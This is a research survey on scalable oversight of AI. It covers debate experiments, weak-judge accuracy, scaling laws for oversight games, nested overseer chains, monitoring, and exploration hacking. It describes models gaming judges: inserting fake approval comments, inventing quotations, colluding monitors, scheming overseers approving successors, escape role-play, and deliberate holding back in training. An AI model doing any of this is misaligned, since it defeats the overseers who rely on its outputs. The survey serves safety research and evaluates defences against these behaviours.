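In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask whether the second debater is necessary. They doubt that a company can count on having two equally capable models, one of them truthful. Mathematicians have known for decades how a weak computer can check the claims of a single powerful one, but the general methods need an exact description of the calculation, and nobody can describe human judgement that exactly. Other researchers have proved that no method with one model works for every calculation that depends on a black box.

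Chen, Kalai and Xi find exceptions, including conclusions that can tolerate a small fraction of wrong human judgements. Suppose a report depends on 10,000 human judgements and its conclusion would hold even if any 2% of them were wrong. Alice lists what people would say in all 10,000 cases, and a checker asks real people about 228 of the cases, chosen at random. If more than 2% of her list is false, the checker has about a 99% chance of finding a false entry. Most of the difficulty in the proof is stopping Alice from changing the list once she knows what the checker will look at.

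This exception requires the same kind of stability as debate. If the conclusion depended on all 10,000 judgements, the checker would have to look at all of them. The other exception requires the source of the answers to have a very regular mathematical structure, which a specially encoded database can have but human judgement probably doesn't.

### When judges share a mistake

The theorems about debate generally assume that people's judgments are correct, so they don't cover mistakes that most people share. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* left open what happens when people are wrong about some questions, and prover-estimator debate doesn't solve this problem either.

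Even a small fraction of shared mistakes can make it impossible to tell an honest Alice from a dishonest one by counting wins and losses. In the three-level example with 1/64, a dishonest Alice loses at least 1.6% of debates if the judges are always right. Suppose they give the wrong verdict at 1% of the end points that Bob's choices reach. An honest Alice might then lose 1% of her debates, while a dishonest Alice might lose only 0.6%, because some of the judges' mistakes are in her favor.

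The company could leave such questions unanswered. If it assumes that judges are wrong at most 1% of the time, it could accept an argument only if a dishonest Alice would lose more than 2% of debates when the judges made no mistakes. A two-level argument with ρ = 4 would qualify, because she would lose at least 1/16 of them, or about 6%. The three-level argument would not qualify, so its question would go unanswered. The company would give up some correct answers to avoid accepting ones that shared mistakes could have decided.

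*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proves that a person who checks a single model's claim, and may make mistakes, can keep the chance of ever accepting a false claim below a chosen level, whatever the model says. For example, a conference organiser might check randomly chosen entries in a schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. But someone has to supply upper limits on how often a false claim would pass a check and how often the person would check wrongly. More checks also raise the chance of rejecting a true claim by accident. If a person performs each check correctly 98% of the time, and one failed check is enough for rejection, a true claim has only about a 36% chance of surviving 50 checks.

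For debate, a company can't get the error limit just by testing judges on ordinary questions, because the debaters influence which questions the judges see. Google DeepMind, which has trained models with debate, expects models trained this way with current methods to learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Judges who err on 1% of ordinary questions could err on 5% of those a trained Alice leads them to. The company would then need to decline the two-level argument too, but it wouldn't learn this from its tests on ordinary questions.

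## Whether help makes a weaker judge more accurate

The theorems about debate take the judge's accuracy as given, but experiments can measure it. Researchers choose questions with known answers, hide the answers from a judge, and count how often the judge is right with and without help. To resemble scalable oversight, the experiment needs a judge who is worse at the questions than the model that helps, so researchers have to create a capability gap.

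### Making a gap

One method is to hide a text from the judge. In the usual design, described in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge hasn't. The judge chooses between two answers to a question about the story, and the debaters can support their arguments with certified quotations from it. This tests whether debate brings out the facts that a judge needs. But the judge could catch up with the debaters by reading the story, while a model more capable than any human expert would still be ahead of a judge who had read everything it had read.

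Other researchers use a weaker model as the judge, which lets them vary the gap in ability by changing models and collect thousands of verdicts cheaply. Google DeepMind, which used this design, warns that its judge and the model under supervision have similar architectures and training, so people overseeing a superhuman model might fail in quite different ways from the judge. But a company may well use last year's model to supervise this year's, and the experiment closely resembles that situation.

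Sandwiching uses non-experts as judges and has experts grade the results. Bowman and colleagues formalized the method in 2022 and found that people who could question an unreliable chatbot answered better than either they or the chatbot did alone. A reviewer who uses an assistant to check an agent's code is in a fairly similar position. But the method can't be used with a model that is more capable than the experts in the subject, because they couldn't grade the results.

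None of these designs directly shows that oversight works on a model more capable than every expert, because someone must know the right answers to score the judge. Tasks that a program can mark are a partial exception, because a full set of tests checks code equally well however capable whoever wrote it was. However, companies have the least need for a judge on these tasks.

### The first debates

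Early results depended heavily on what the judge could see. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns about stories hidden from the judges didn't make the judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had more success with skilled human debaters, but not with GPT-4 debaters. Khan and colleagues (2024) then found that debates between models made both human judges and weaker model judges more accurate, and that accuracy rose further when the debaters were made more persuasive.

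That last result was encouraging, because one might have expected persuasive debaters to mislead the judge. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes in its review of this work that the advantage of debate shrank when the judge could also see the passage. Some of the gain had come from debaters giving the judge evidence from the passage rather than helping the judge check an argument.

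Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested mathematics, coding and logic questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, and got mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, summarise these results as showing that debate had little benefit over simply asking the judge the question. Debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, or was the same model.

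This pattern is discouraging for the running example. A reviewer can usually open every file in a code change but lacks the time or skill to see what is wrong with it, and a quotation from the code won't provide either.

### What the consultant has to defend

Most of these studies compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human ratings, where nobody argues the other side.

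In the early studies, the consultant usually had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would therefore score 50%, however much the consultant knew. If the same consultant could choose which answer to defend, and chose the right one 90% of the time, that judge would score 90%. A debate accuracy of 80% would then look 30 points better than consultancy with assigned answers and 10 points worse than consultancy with chosen ones.

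*Open consultancy* removes this handicap by letting the consultant choose which answer to defend. It seems the fairer comparison if the model is basically honest, because developers don't normally order a model to defend an answer it would reject. But it is too generous if the model is scheming, since a scheming model may choose a wrong answer and defend it as well as it can. Assigned consultancy at least tests whether the judge can tell when a consultant is wrong.

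### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, uses open consultancy as its main baseline. A stronger model, the *proposer*, writes an answer and argues for it. In the debate condition, the same model also plays a critic, which reads the answer and decides whether to agree. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judges whether the proposer's answer is correct.

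The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer an abstract rule and produce exactly the right grid. The judge could see both the problem and the proposed answer, so the critic had no private facts to reveal.

The study scores judges by *macro-F1* instead of accuracy. A judge's F1 score for "correct" combines the share of its "correct" verdicts that are right with the share of right answers it calls "correct". The score for "incorrect" is calculated the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 60% of the answers are right and the judge approves every answer, its accuracy is 60% but its macro-F1 is only about 0.38, because it catches no wrong answers and so scores zero for "incorrect".

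| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Share of tasks the judge solves alone | Gain in macro-F1 from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | 1.4 (not significant) |
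| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |

Debate might raise a judge's macro-F1 only by making the judge more suspicious. In the example where 60% of answers are right, a judge that switched from approving every answer to tossing a coin would raise its macro-F1 from 0.38 to about 0.49 without getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The error rates suggest that the help did more than make judges more suspicious. In the three pairings where accuracy improved, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often but rejected right answers about as often as before. Judges who had only become more suspicious would have rejected more right answers too. The drop in wrong approvals is also the improvement that developers who train on the verdicts should want most.

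Judges gained accuracy when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairings without a gain, critic and judge were about equally good at this. The judge's own ability to solve the tasks doesn't explain the gains. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight but benefited a lot, while gpt-oss-20B solved most of its problems and didn't benefit.

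The judges also differed in how often they checked the work themselves, which reviewers recorded from transcripts with correct verdicts. In the pairings where accuracy improved, the judge had checked the work at least 88% of the time under both full formats. The gpt-oss judge checked it 82% of the time with a consultant but only 31% when a critic was added, and started summarising what the two sides said instead.

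*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* calls this explanation a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings. There is also reason to doubt how far it extends to hostile models. In the successful pairings, the judge only matched its critic, with a final score within three points of the critic's own, and the critic had no incentive to lie. The checking rates cover only verdicts that turned out correct, so they don't show how well a judge would resist a critic that was trying to mislead it.

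One independent critique accounted for almost all of the gain, and further speeches made no measurable difference. Adding a second consultant didn't close the gap on the code problems, so the benefit didn't come only from using more computing power. For a company that wants to label an agent's code changes, this suggests getting one good critique of each change before trying longer debates.

### What the judge believed beforehand

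To tell whether debates help a judge, we need to compare its accuracy before and after reading them. In the study by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before reading the debates and 79% of the time after.

Researchers can deal with this by having a separate group answer without help. Carro and colleagues instead asked every judge for an answer before and after the debate. They could then count how many judges changed from a wrong answer to a right one and how many changed from right to wrong, which comparing two averages would not show.

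The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never worked will tend to choose the false statement, so they also asked participants about this kind of general belief and balanced each experiment so that roughly half started with a mistaken belief.

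Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued, one for each of the two statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn. In the consultancy condition, a single copy defended an assigned statement and the participant could ask it questions. The researchers kept responses from 507 people across five experiments.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92), correcting 19 people and misleading 4. Consultancy corrected 16 people and misled 18, so the number who were right fell from 41 of 80 to 39.

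The evidence for debate is considerably stronger when the analysis includes the judges' answers from before they received help. After the help, the debate group was nine points more accurate than the consultancy group, and by a rough calculation chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. But the two groups' changes in accuracy from before to after the help differed by 19 points, which chance would produce only about 3% of the time, before any correction for the number of comparisons.

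The debate group was less accurate at the start, and people who are mostly wrong have more room to improve, but this doesn't explain the whole result. If the 23 people who changed their minds had been a random selection, 13 or 14 of them would have moved to the right answer. Instead, 19 did.

A final accuracy of 57.6% is still poor when guessing gives 50%. Those who began with the wrong general belief improved from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong after reading a debate in which one side told the truth. People who answered about a different statement on the same topic after the debate were right 58.4% of the time, which isn't significantly better than guessing. Debate helped these judges, but their verdicts were still wrong too often for a developer to want to train a model on them.

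Carro and colleagues assigned the consultant's position, so a participant who always believed the consultant would score 50% on average, close to the 49% they observed. The result is therefore weak evidence of how people would do with a consultant that chose its own answer. It is more worrying that hearing only the consultant's side raised average confidence from 57% to 73% while accuracy fell slightly. Hearing both sides in a debate raised confidence less, from 58% to 68%.

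In an earlier study, Rahman and colleagues (2025) also sorted judges by their prior beliefs, using claims about COVID-19 and climate change. According to Carro and colleagues, the human judges in that study gained less from debate, though they were more accurate to begin with.

### Why people gained and most models didn't

Carro and colleagues ran more than 40 further experiments with language models as judges. When the models answered from their own knowledge, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o barely changed, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 got worse by similar amounts with debate and with consultancy.

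Claude judged these questions more accurately than people did, although the paper's title could suggest the opposite. Claude was right 79% of the time even after the debates had lowered its accuracy, compared with 58% for people after debates had raised theirs. The models' training data probably included many of the facts, so the debates gave them little new information and plenty that could lead them to wrong answers.

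To imitate people who start out wrong, the researchers instructed the models acting as judges to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate hardly changed Claude's average accuracy, which went from 52.3% to 50.8%. Judges with the true belief became slightly more accurate, while those with the false belief fell from 13% to 8%. Consultancy made the first group less accurate and the second more accurate, as one would expect if Claude mostly deferred to whoever was speaking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate raised accuracy by ten points.

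These shifts are hard to interpret because the instructions told the model both to answer from an assigned point of view and to change its mind if it met strong enough reasons. A model that sticks to a false belief may just be following the first instruction.

The two 2026 studies seem to conflict, because model judges became more accurate in most pairings in one and in few in the other. Their designs explain much of the difference. In the study of code and puzzles, the critic could agree with a correct answer. In the study of scientific facts, one debater always had to defend a falsehood and was as capable as its opponent, so it could mislead a judge who already knew the answer.

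The tasks also differ. A judge can test a claim that a program fails on a certain input by working through the program, but it can't work out by reasoning whether the United States banned supersonic flights. It has to remember the answer or decide whom to believe, which makes it much harder to check the debate claim by claim.

The studies do agree that debate helps when it gives the judge something the judge lacks. It gave the human participants information about an unfamiliar subject, as it had for judges who hadn't read the story. It showed Gemini 3 Flash a specific flaw in a grid, which the model could then check. Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-20B either already had what debate offered or couldn't use it.

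Neither study, however, tests the judgement a company most needs. The statements about science were short and simple to understand, and no domain experts had verified them. The programming problems had answers that a program could mark. Whether a research report draws the right conclusion from messy data is a harder question than either, and a judge may be uncertain about it for several reasons at once. (Nor did either study set out to produce obfuscated arguments.)

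### More than one judge

A company could also ask several judges. Carro and colleagues sorted participants who had seen the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 31 groups before the debate and in 45 afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the 45 to 47.

Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, but their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Among language models, discussion could lower accuracy, which fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when panels of three copies of Claude had to reach a consensus. This was largely because panels with a well-informed majority gave up correct answers. Judges in the minority tended to give way whether or not they were right.

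Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from five different models from 58.3% to 64.3%. But the researchers had also given these judges different demographic identities, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no reliable difference, which fits the general worry that judges make the same mistakes.

Judges' confidence may be an easier guide to whether they are right. Among people who had read a debate, those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall. Only 28% were that confident, so a company that relied only on their answers would leave most questions undecided. It would also have to make sure that their confidence came from hearing both sides, given how consultancy affected judges' confidence.

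### Training with debate

All the studies so far used existing models without further training. A judge that can assess these models' arguments may be less accurate once models have learned through training what persuades it.

Early attempts to train models to debate did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, reported the first success. It again used questions about stories and assigned each debater a side.

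In August 2026, Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, using only the verdicts of a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. In the baseline, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In debate, the same model also played Bob, who criticised the solution before the judge decided and gained whatever share of the reward Alice lost. The judge never saw the correct answers, but the researchers could use them to check the results.

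Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments in the judge's voice, as if it had already approved her work. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. Her reward kept rising as her accuracy fell. Meanwhile, the judge shortened its written reasoning from about 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy didn't collapse. Her best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on the correct answers.

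The lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point gain, which is small. On a real research task nobody has the correct answers, so a company couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop. It needs a method whose accuracy doesn't fall if training runs too long.

Bob, the critic, at first won almost every debate by writing at great length, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. The researchers solved this by limiting Bob's critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but that also left less room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading questions. Telling Bob to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because Bob's reward depended on Alice losing.

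Yet Alice's mathematics improved even where Bob was dishonest. Wells and colleagues similarly found in 2026, with smaller models, that answers became more accurate while the critic learned to make spurious objections that the judge accepted. This may be tolerable if the company only wants Alice's solutions, but it is a serious problem if the same model will later act as a critic or monitor, or if the company wants to know what is wrong with a particular answer.

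Bob's difficulties are also relevant to the hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute. In a separate test, Google DeepMind rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the *true* verdict, scoring him against the correct answers. He easily learned to recognise correct solutions, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth.

There is less evidence on the rules designed to prevent obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained language models on prover-estimator debate, the version in which Bob estimates probabilities. They report that the incentives were misaligned even though they had matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

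Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training at all. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment studied this using a substitute for training that needs less compute. For each of 28 questions in programming, formal proofs and puzzles, it generated many solutions and many critiques of each, then worked out which solution would do best if the solver and the critic could each pick their strongest attempt from about ten. On the programming questions, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, but choosing the critic's strongest critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference.

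Google DeepMind found the opposite in preliminary runs, where a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. The difference may come from how long Alice has to adapt. Training can reward a trick that works on every question, such as imitating the judge, but picking the best of ten solutions to one question can't. An untrained critic might therefore look good enough in the best-of-ten test but fail once Alice has trained against it for thousands of steps.

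## What happens as the capability gap grows

Experiments on debate usually compare a handful of judges and debaters. They can show that debate works for one pair of models and fails for another, but not how quickly oversight gets worse as the capability gap widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having language models of different strengths play against each other in games that resemble oversight.

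### Oversight as a game between unequal players

In each game, one model is the overseer and another tries to defeat it. Engels and colleagues score both with Elo ratings, the system that chess uses to compare players. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If the overseer is rated d points above its opponent, its chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. An overseer 200 points behind wins about 24% of games, and one 400 points behind wins about 9%.

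Each model gets one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, because a model that is good at finding hidden flaws may be bad at hiding them. Engels and colleagues then compare these ratings with the model's general capability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" predicts that a model's rating in a game rises with general capability between two plateaus. On the lower plateau, the model can't really play, so a small increase in capability makes no difference. On the upper plateau, it already plays perfectly, so more capability doesn't help. Between them, the paper assumes the rating rises in a straight line. If the slope is 0.5, a model that gains 100 points of general capability gains 50 points in the game.

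They checked this with a simple counting game. Two players take turns counting up, each saying between one and four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11 and 16. Various models wrote programs to play the game. The programs' ratings showed both plateaus and the rise between them, with some exceptions among the weaker models.

The upper plateau offers the most hope for oversight. If a company accepts a mathematical claim only with a formal proof, a simple program can check the proof perfectly, so a more capable agent is no more likely to get a false proof past it. But few checks on a research report are this reliable.

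### Results from four games

Engels and colleagues then studied four games that are closer to real oversight. The table shows how each side's rating changes with general capability, and the researchers' estimates of how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points more capable than the first overseer. The estimates assume the company makes the best use of overseers of intermediate capability.

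| Game | The overseer's task | As general capability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players try to identify a sixth who is secretly working against them | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseers improve, debaters stay about the same | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains a deliberately hidden flaw | Attackers improve quickly, overseers hardly at all | 10.0% |
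| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company in a role-played scenario | Overseers improve, the escaping AI stays about the same | 9.4% |

Oversight can fail often even when overseers gain more from capability than their opponents do. This happens in Wargames, where oversight succeeds least often because the escaping AI starts with such a large advantage. In Backdoor Code, the overseers start ahead but gain very little as models improve. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for forms of oversight in which the overseer starts ahead and is the only side that benefits much from greater capability.

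Debate comes closest to this, but its 51.7% is less impressive than it looks beside the other figures, because a judge choosing between the two sides at random would pick the right one in half of single debates. The slopes in the table come from one set of questions, and on another set neither judges nor debaters improved much.

All four percentages are also projections beyond the data. The team's online summary, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, lists models with general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of only 274 points. None of these models is close to the best models of 2026.

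The projection for Backdoor Code seems especially doubtful. Even the strongest attackers didn't win much more than 50% of their games against the weakest overseers. More capable attackers won more often because more of their hidden flaws worked, but their working flaws were no harder to detect than those of weaker attackers. That advantage must stop growing once nearly all the flaws work, yet the projection extends the straight line indefinitely.

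### A chain of overseers

A weak overseer could supervise a much stronger model through a chain of intermediate models. In *nested oversight*, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger model. Recursive reward modelling has a similar structure, in which each agent helps a person judge the next.

Some invented numbers illustrate how this could help. Suppose the first overseer and the final model are 800 points apart in general capability. The rules of the game give the overseer a 400-point advantage, so it would beat an equally capable opponent 91% of the time. Each point of general capability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. The company divides the 800 points into n equal steps, and every step must succeed. The chance of overall success is then

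P(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((800/n − 400)/400))]ⁿ.

| Number of steps | Capability gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |
| 20 | 40 | 89% | 9% |

Going from one step to two helps a great deal, because each overseer faces an opponent 400 points ahead instead of 800, and the advantage from the rules cancels out a 400-point gap. Going from four to eight makes each step only slightly safer, since no overseer can do better than 91% however small the gap, and it doubles the number of steps that can fail. With these numbers, four steps work best, and twenty are about as bad as one.

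Even the best result in this example is a two-thirds chance of failure. Improving the rules would help more than adding steps. With rules that gave the overseer an 800-point advantage, four or five steps would succeed 88% of the time. With rules that gave it no advantage, one step would succeed 1% of the time and two steps 0.8%, so adding the second step would make oversight less likely to succeed.

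The model that Engels and colleagues use reduces to this formula when both sides gain one point in the game for each point of general capability. In that model, too, a single step is best when the rules don't favour the overseer. When the rules favour the overseer very strongly, the best step is about 174 points, whatever the total gap. These results assume equal steps, and a chain with unequal steps might do better.

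In the full model, the two sides can improve at different rates, so the overseer's advantage can grow or shrink along the chain. If the overseer in the example gained only half a point for each point of general capability, while its opponent still gained a whole point, the overseer's 400-point advantage would disappear by the end of the chain. A four-step chain would then succeed only 9% of the time, and the best choice would be two steps, with a 12% success rate.

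Something similar happens in Backdoor Code, where two steps are best for a limited range of gaps and one step is best for larger gaps. In the other three games, the best number of steps keeps rising as the gap grows. In all four games, though, the estimated chance of success falls quickly towards zero once the gap exceeds about 1,000 points.

### From games to real work

The 10% for Backdoor Code is not an estimate of how likely a company would be to catch its agent sabotaging real code. The game uses single programs with flaws that are often obvious to people, whereas a real attack might involve several files. In Wargames, a model only has to describe an escape that another model, the narrator, finds convincing. Carrying out the plan could be much harder. On the other hand, the researchers only told the models to be deceptive, and models trained to deceive might do better.

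Chatbot Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of general capability because they partly reflect what people like. Training on human ratings has the same weakness. A single rating also doesn't show how much the capability gap varies between tasks.

The finding that some kinds of oversight get worse much faster than others seems more likely to carry over to real work than the exact percentages. But the percentages are so low that even large errors in them might not change the conclusion much. Engels and colleagues mention the American standard for nuclear reactors, which requires the chance of core damage to be less than 1 in 10,000 each year. To fail that rarely in a single game, an overseer would need a rating 1,600 points above its opponent's.

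### Whether the steps are independent

The researchers played only single-step games. They estimated a chain's chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at each step, which assumes that the steps are independent. They acknowledge that in practice errors could build up or partly cancel out.

Multiplying the steps' success rates may be too pessimistic if the overseers all have the same strengths and weaknesses. In the four-step example, each step succeeds 76% of the time. If the four steps always succeeded or failed together, the chain would succeed 76% of the time, rather than the 33% that multiplying gives.

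But a step can succeed and still leave the next overseer slightly worse than it should be. For example, a reviewer might stop an agent from planting security holes but miss that the agent has learned to ignore a certain kind of bug. If each success left the next overseer a further 50 points weaker at its job, the four steps would succeed 76%, 70%, 64% and 57% of the time, and the chance of all four succeeding would fall to 20%.

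A company would also have to repeat the process for later models. Engels and colleagues point out that even a small chance of failure adds up with regular repetition. If each attempt had a 90% chance of success, the company would have less than an even chance of succeeding seven times in a row.

### Whether a checked model deserves trust

The chain's most important assumption is that a model that has passed its own check can be trusted to oversee the next one. The four games don't test this. An overseer that wins at Backdoor Code has identified a program with a hidden flaw, but it hasn't made the attacker honest. Somebody would still need to train the attacker to be a trustworthy overseer and show that the training had worked.

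Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming, and a check catches 76% of scheming models and never rejects an honest one. If the model passes, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 6%. But if scheming models behave perfectly until they become overseers, the check catches none of them and the chance remains 20%.

A scheming overseer could then approve a scheming successor on purpose. The chance of failure at that step would depend little on the difference in their ratings. A company could reduce this danger by keeping earlier overseers involved, so that a new model's approval is never enough alone. But the earlier overseers are further behind the model they have to check, which is the problem the chain was meant to solve.

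Control usually relies on monitors that are too weak to scheme. In nested oversight, overseers further up the chain may be capable of scheming, so the company eventually has to rely on evidence about their motives. This makes nested oversight much harder to justify under control's pessimistic assumptions than under those of scalable oversight.

### Choosing a monitor when the gap is wide

In scalable oversight, as the gap widens, more bad work gets high ratings and training reinforces more of it. Debate may slow this decline because a capable critic helps the judge. However, Engels and colleagues assume that the debaters argue against each other, and they warn that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

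Control involves the same choice between weak help and help that may be hostile. Suppose an older model that the company trusts catches 40% of harmful actions. A copy of the agent would catch 80% if it did its job, but none if it colluded. On average, the copy would catch more as long as the chance of collusion was below 50%. If a new agent is so capable that the older model catches only 10% of its harmful actions, and a copy of it would still catch 80% without collusion, that threshold rises to 87.5%.

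A widening gap therefore gives companies a reason to use monitors they trust less. The averages are misleading, though, because the relevant figure is the chance of collusion when the agent is scheming, and a copy of a scheming agent is probably scheming too. Running both monitors would guarantee at least the 10% from the older model, but no more than that if the copy colludes.

Limits on what an agent can reach depend less directly on the capability gap. An agent without a network connection can't easily send a file to an outside server, even if nobody understands its code. But someone still has to judge any of the agent's work that the company uses.

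In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind expects monitoring to benefit from AI progress, because better models can also be better monitors. This is true, but a company could keep the capability gap between overseer and attacker constant and still become less safe. In the example where overseers improve half as fast as attackers, an overseer that starts 100 points behind the attacker succeeds 85% of the time. After both gain 800 points of general capability, the gap is still 100 points, but the overseer succeeds 36% of the time. Google DeepMind's plan covers models over the next several increases in scale and leaves the new risks from superintelligence to later work.

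### Measurements from 2026

Later studies have tested monitors on agents that carry out longer tasks, with mixed results. *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, found that a better way of organising the monitor's work let weaker models oversee stronger agents. When people reviewed only the cases the monitor had flagged, detection rose by a further 15% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. However, agents that knew about the monitoring were substantially harder to catch, and telling the monitor more about what to expect helped less than the researchers had hoped.

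*No One Monitor Fits All*, also from ICLR 2026, is less encouraging. It compared several monitoring strategies and found that each helped strong monitors more than weak ones such as GPT-4o-mini. Giving monitors more information sometimes made them perform worse, because the agent's reasoning could mislead them.

The two papers are compatible if a monitor needs some minimum ability before a better method can help it much. The lower plateau in the game ratings would also suggest such a minimum. Neither result shows how many rating points a better method adds, so they can't establish how wide a capability gap a company could safely allow.

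Companies can also spend more on computing. According to *Monitoring Monitorability* (ICML 2026), more computing time helps a weak monitor oversee a strong agent, and it helps more if the monitor can read the agent's written reasoning. At the same level of capability, a smaller agent that reasons for longer can also be easier to monitor than a larger one that reasons less, though it costs more to run.

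## Whether good behaviour in training lasts in deployment

Even if debate works as intended and the overseer's verdicts stay accurate however capable the agent becomes, the debate-based safety case depends on three more claims: that training reached the intended result, that the agent's behaviour won't get worse in deployment, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. Accurate verdicts help with all three but aren't enough to establish any of them.

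### Behaviour that training never sees

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own training data. It attempts a task several times, the overseer scores the attempts, and training makes those that score above average more likely. If seven attempts score 0 and an eighth scores 1, the average is 0.125, and training reinforces the behaviour that produced the eighth. If the model never makes a successful attempt, every score equals the average, so training has no better behaviour to reinforce.

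Even a perfectly accurate reward has no effect on behaviour that a model never tries, and a model could take advantage of this. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines exploration hacking as an agent strategically changing what it tries during training to influence the result.

In debate, this could let false reports win. Suppose Alice's report on honesty training contains a flaw, and Bob knows an objection that would expose it but never raises it. The judge hears no good argument against the report and sides with Alice, so training reinforces it. Bob may have a motive to stay silent, because the same model plays both sides in the safety case sketch. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* points out that this danger remains even if every strategy that earns the highest reward is safe, because training may never reach one.

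Rewards that have levelled off don't rule this out. Suppose Bob would stumble on the winning objection once in 1,000 debates. Over 10,000 debates, he would almost certainly raise it at least once, and training could begin to reinforce it. If he instead avoids it so reliably that he raises it only once in a billion debates, the chance that he raises it at all in those 10,000 is 0.001%. His rewards would then level off just as they would if no such objection existed.

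A model may also fail to try a good strategy because it is hard to find. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the model isn't missing out on substantial reward, whatever the reason. They see it as an advantage that developers don't need to define or detect scheming. But the guarantee is much less useful if the reward is inaccurate, since a model that explores thoroughly may just find more ways to fool the judge.

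### What an exploration guarantee would need

To show that a model isn't holding back, a developer needs to estimate how well it could do. One way is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If she won 70% of debates before and still wins 69% afterwards, she probably wasn't neglecting a much better strategy. If she falls to 50%, the original training missed something. But a scheming Bob could hold back in the extra training too, and Alice would then pass the test even if she was neglecting a better strategy.

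A weaker model that the company trusts could supply a more independent estimate. Buhl and colleagues suggest sampling many answers from it and taking the best, to see how much reward is reachable with extra sampling. If the best of 100 answers from last year's model beats what the new model usually produces, the new model is earning less reward than it could. If it doesn't, the company learns less, because the new model may have abilities that the old one wouldn't show in any number of attempts.

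Other ideas include training a separate model to predict how much more reward could be found through further exploration, and studying the original model's internal workings for signs that its training was incomplete. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that a guarantee will need new techniques for studying models' internal workings.

In 2025, researchers knew very little about how serious exploration hacking was. Jang and colleagues have since tested whether a model can do it at all. They trained models with 14 billion parameters to hold back on certain biology or programming tasks, then tried to recover the lost performance with reinforcement learning. Some of the models resisted the reinforcement learning while performing normally on other tasks.

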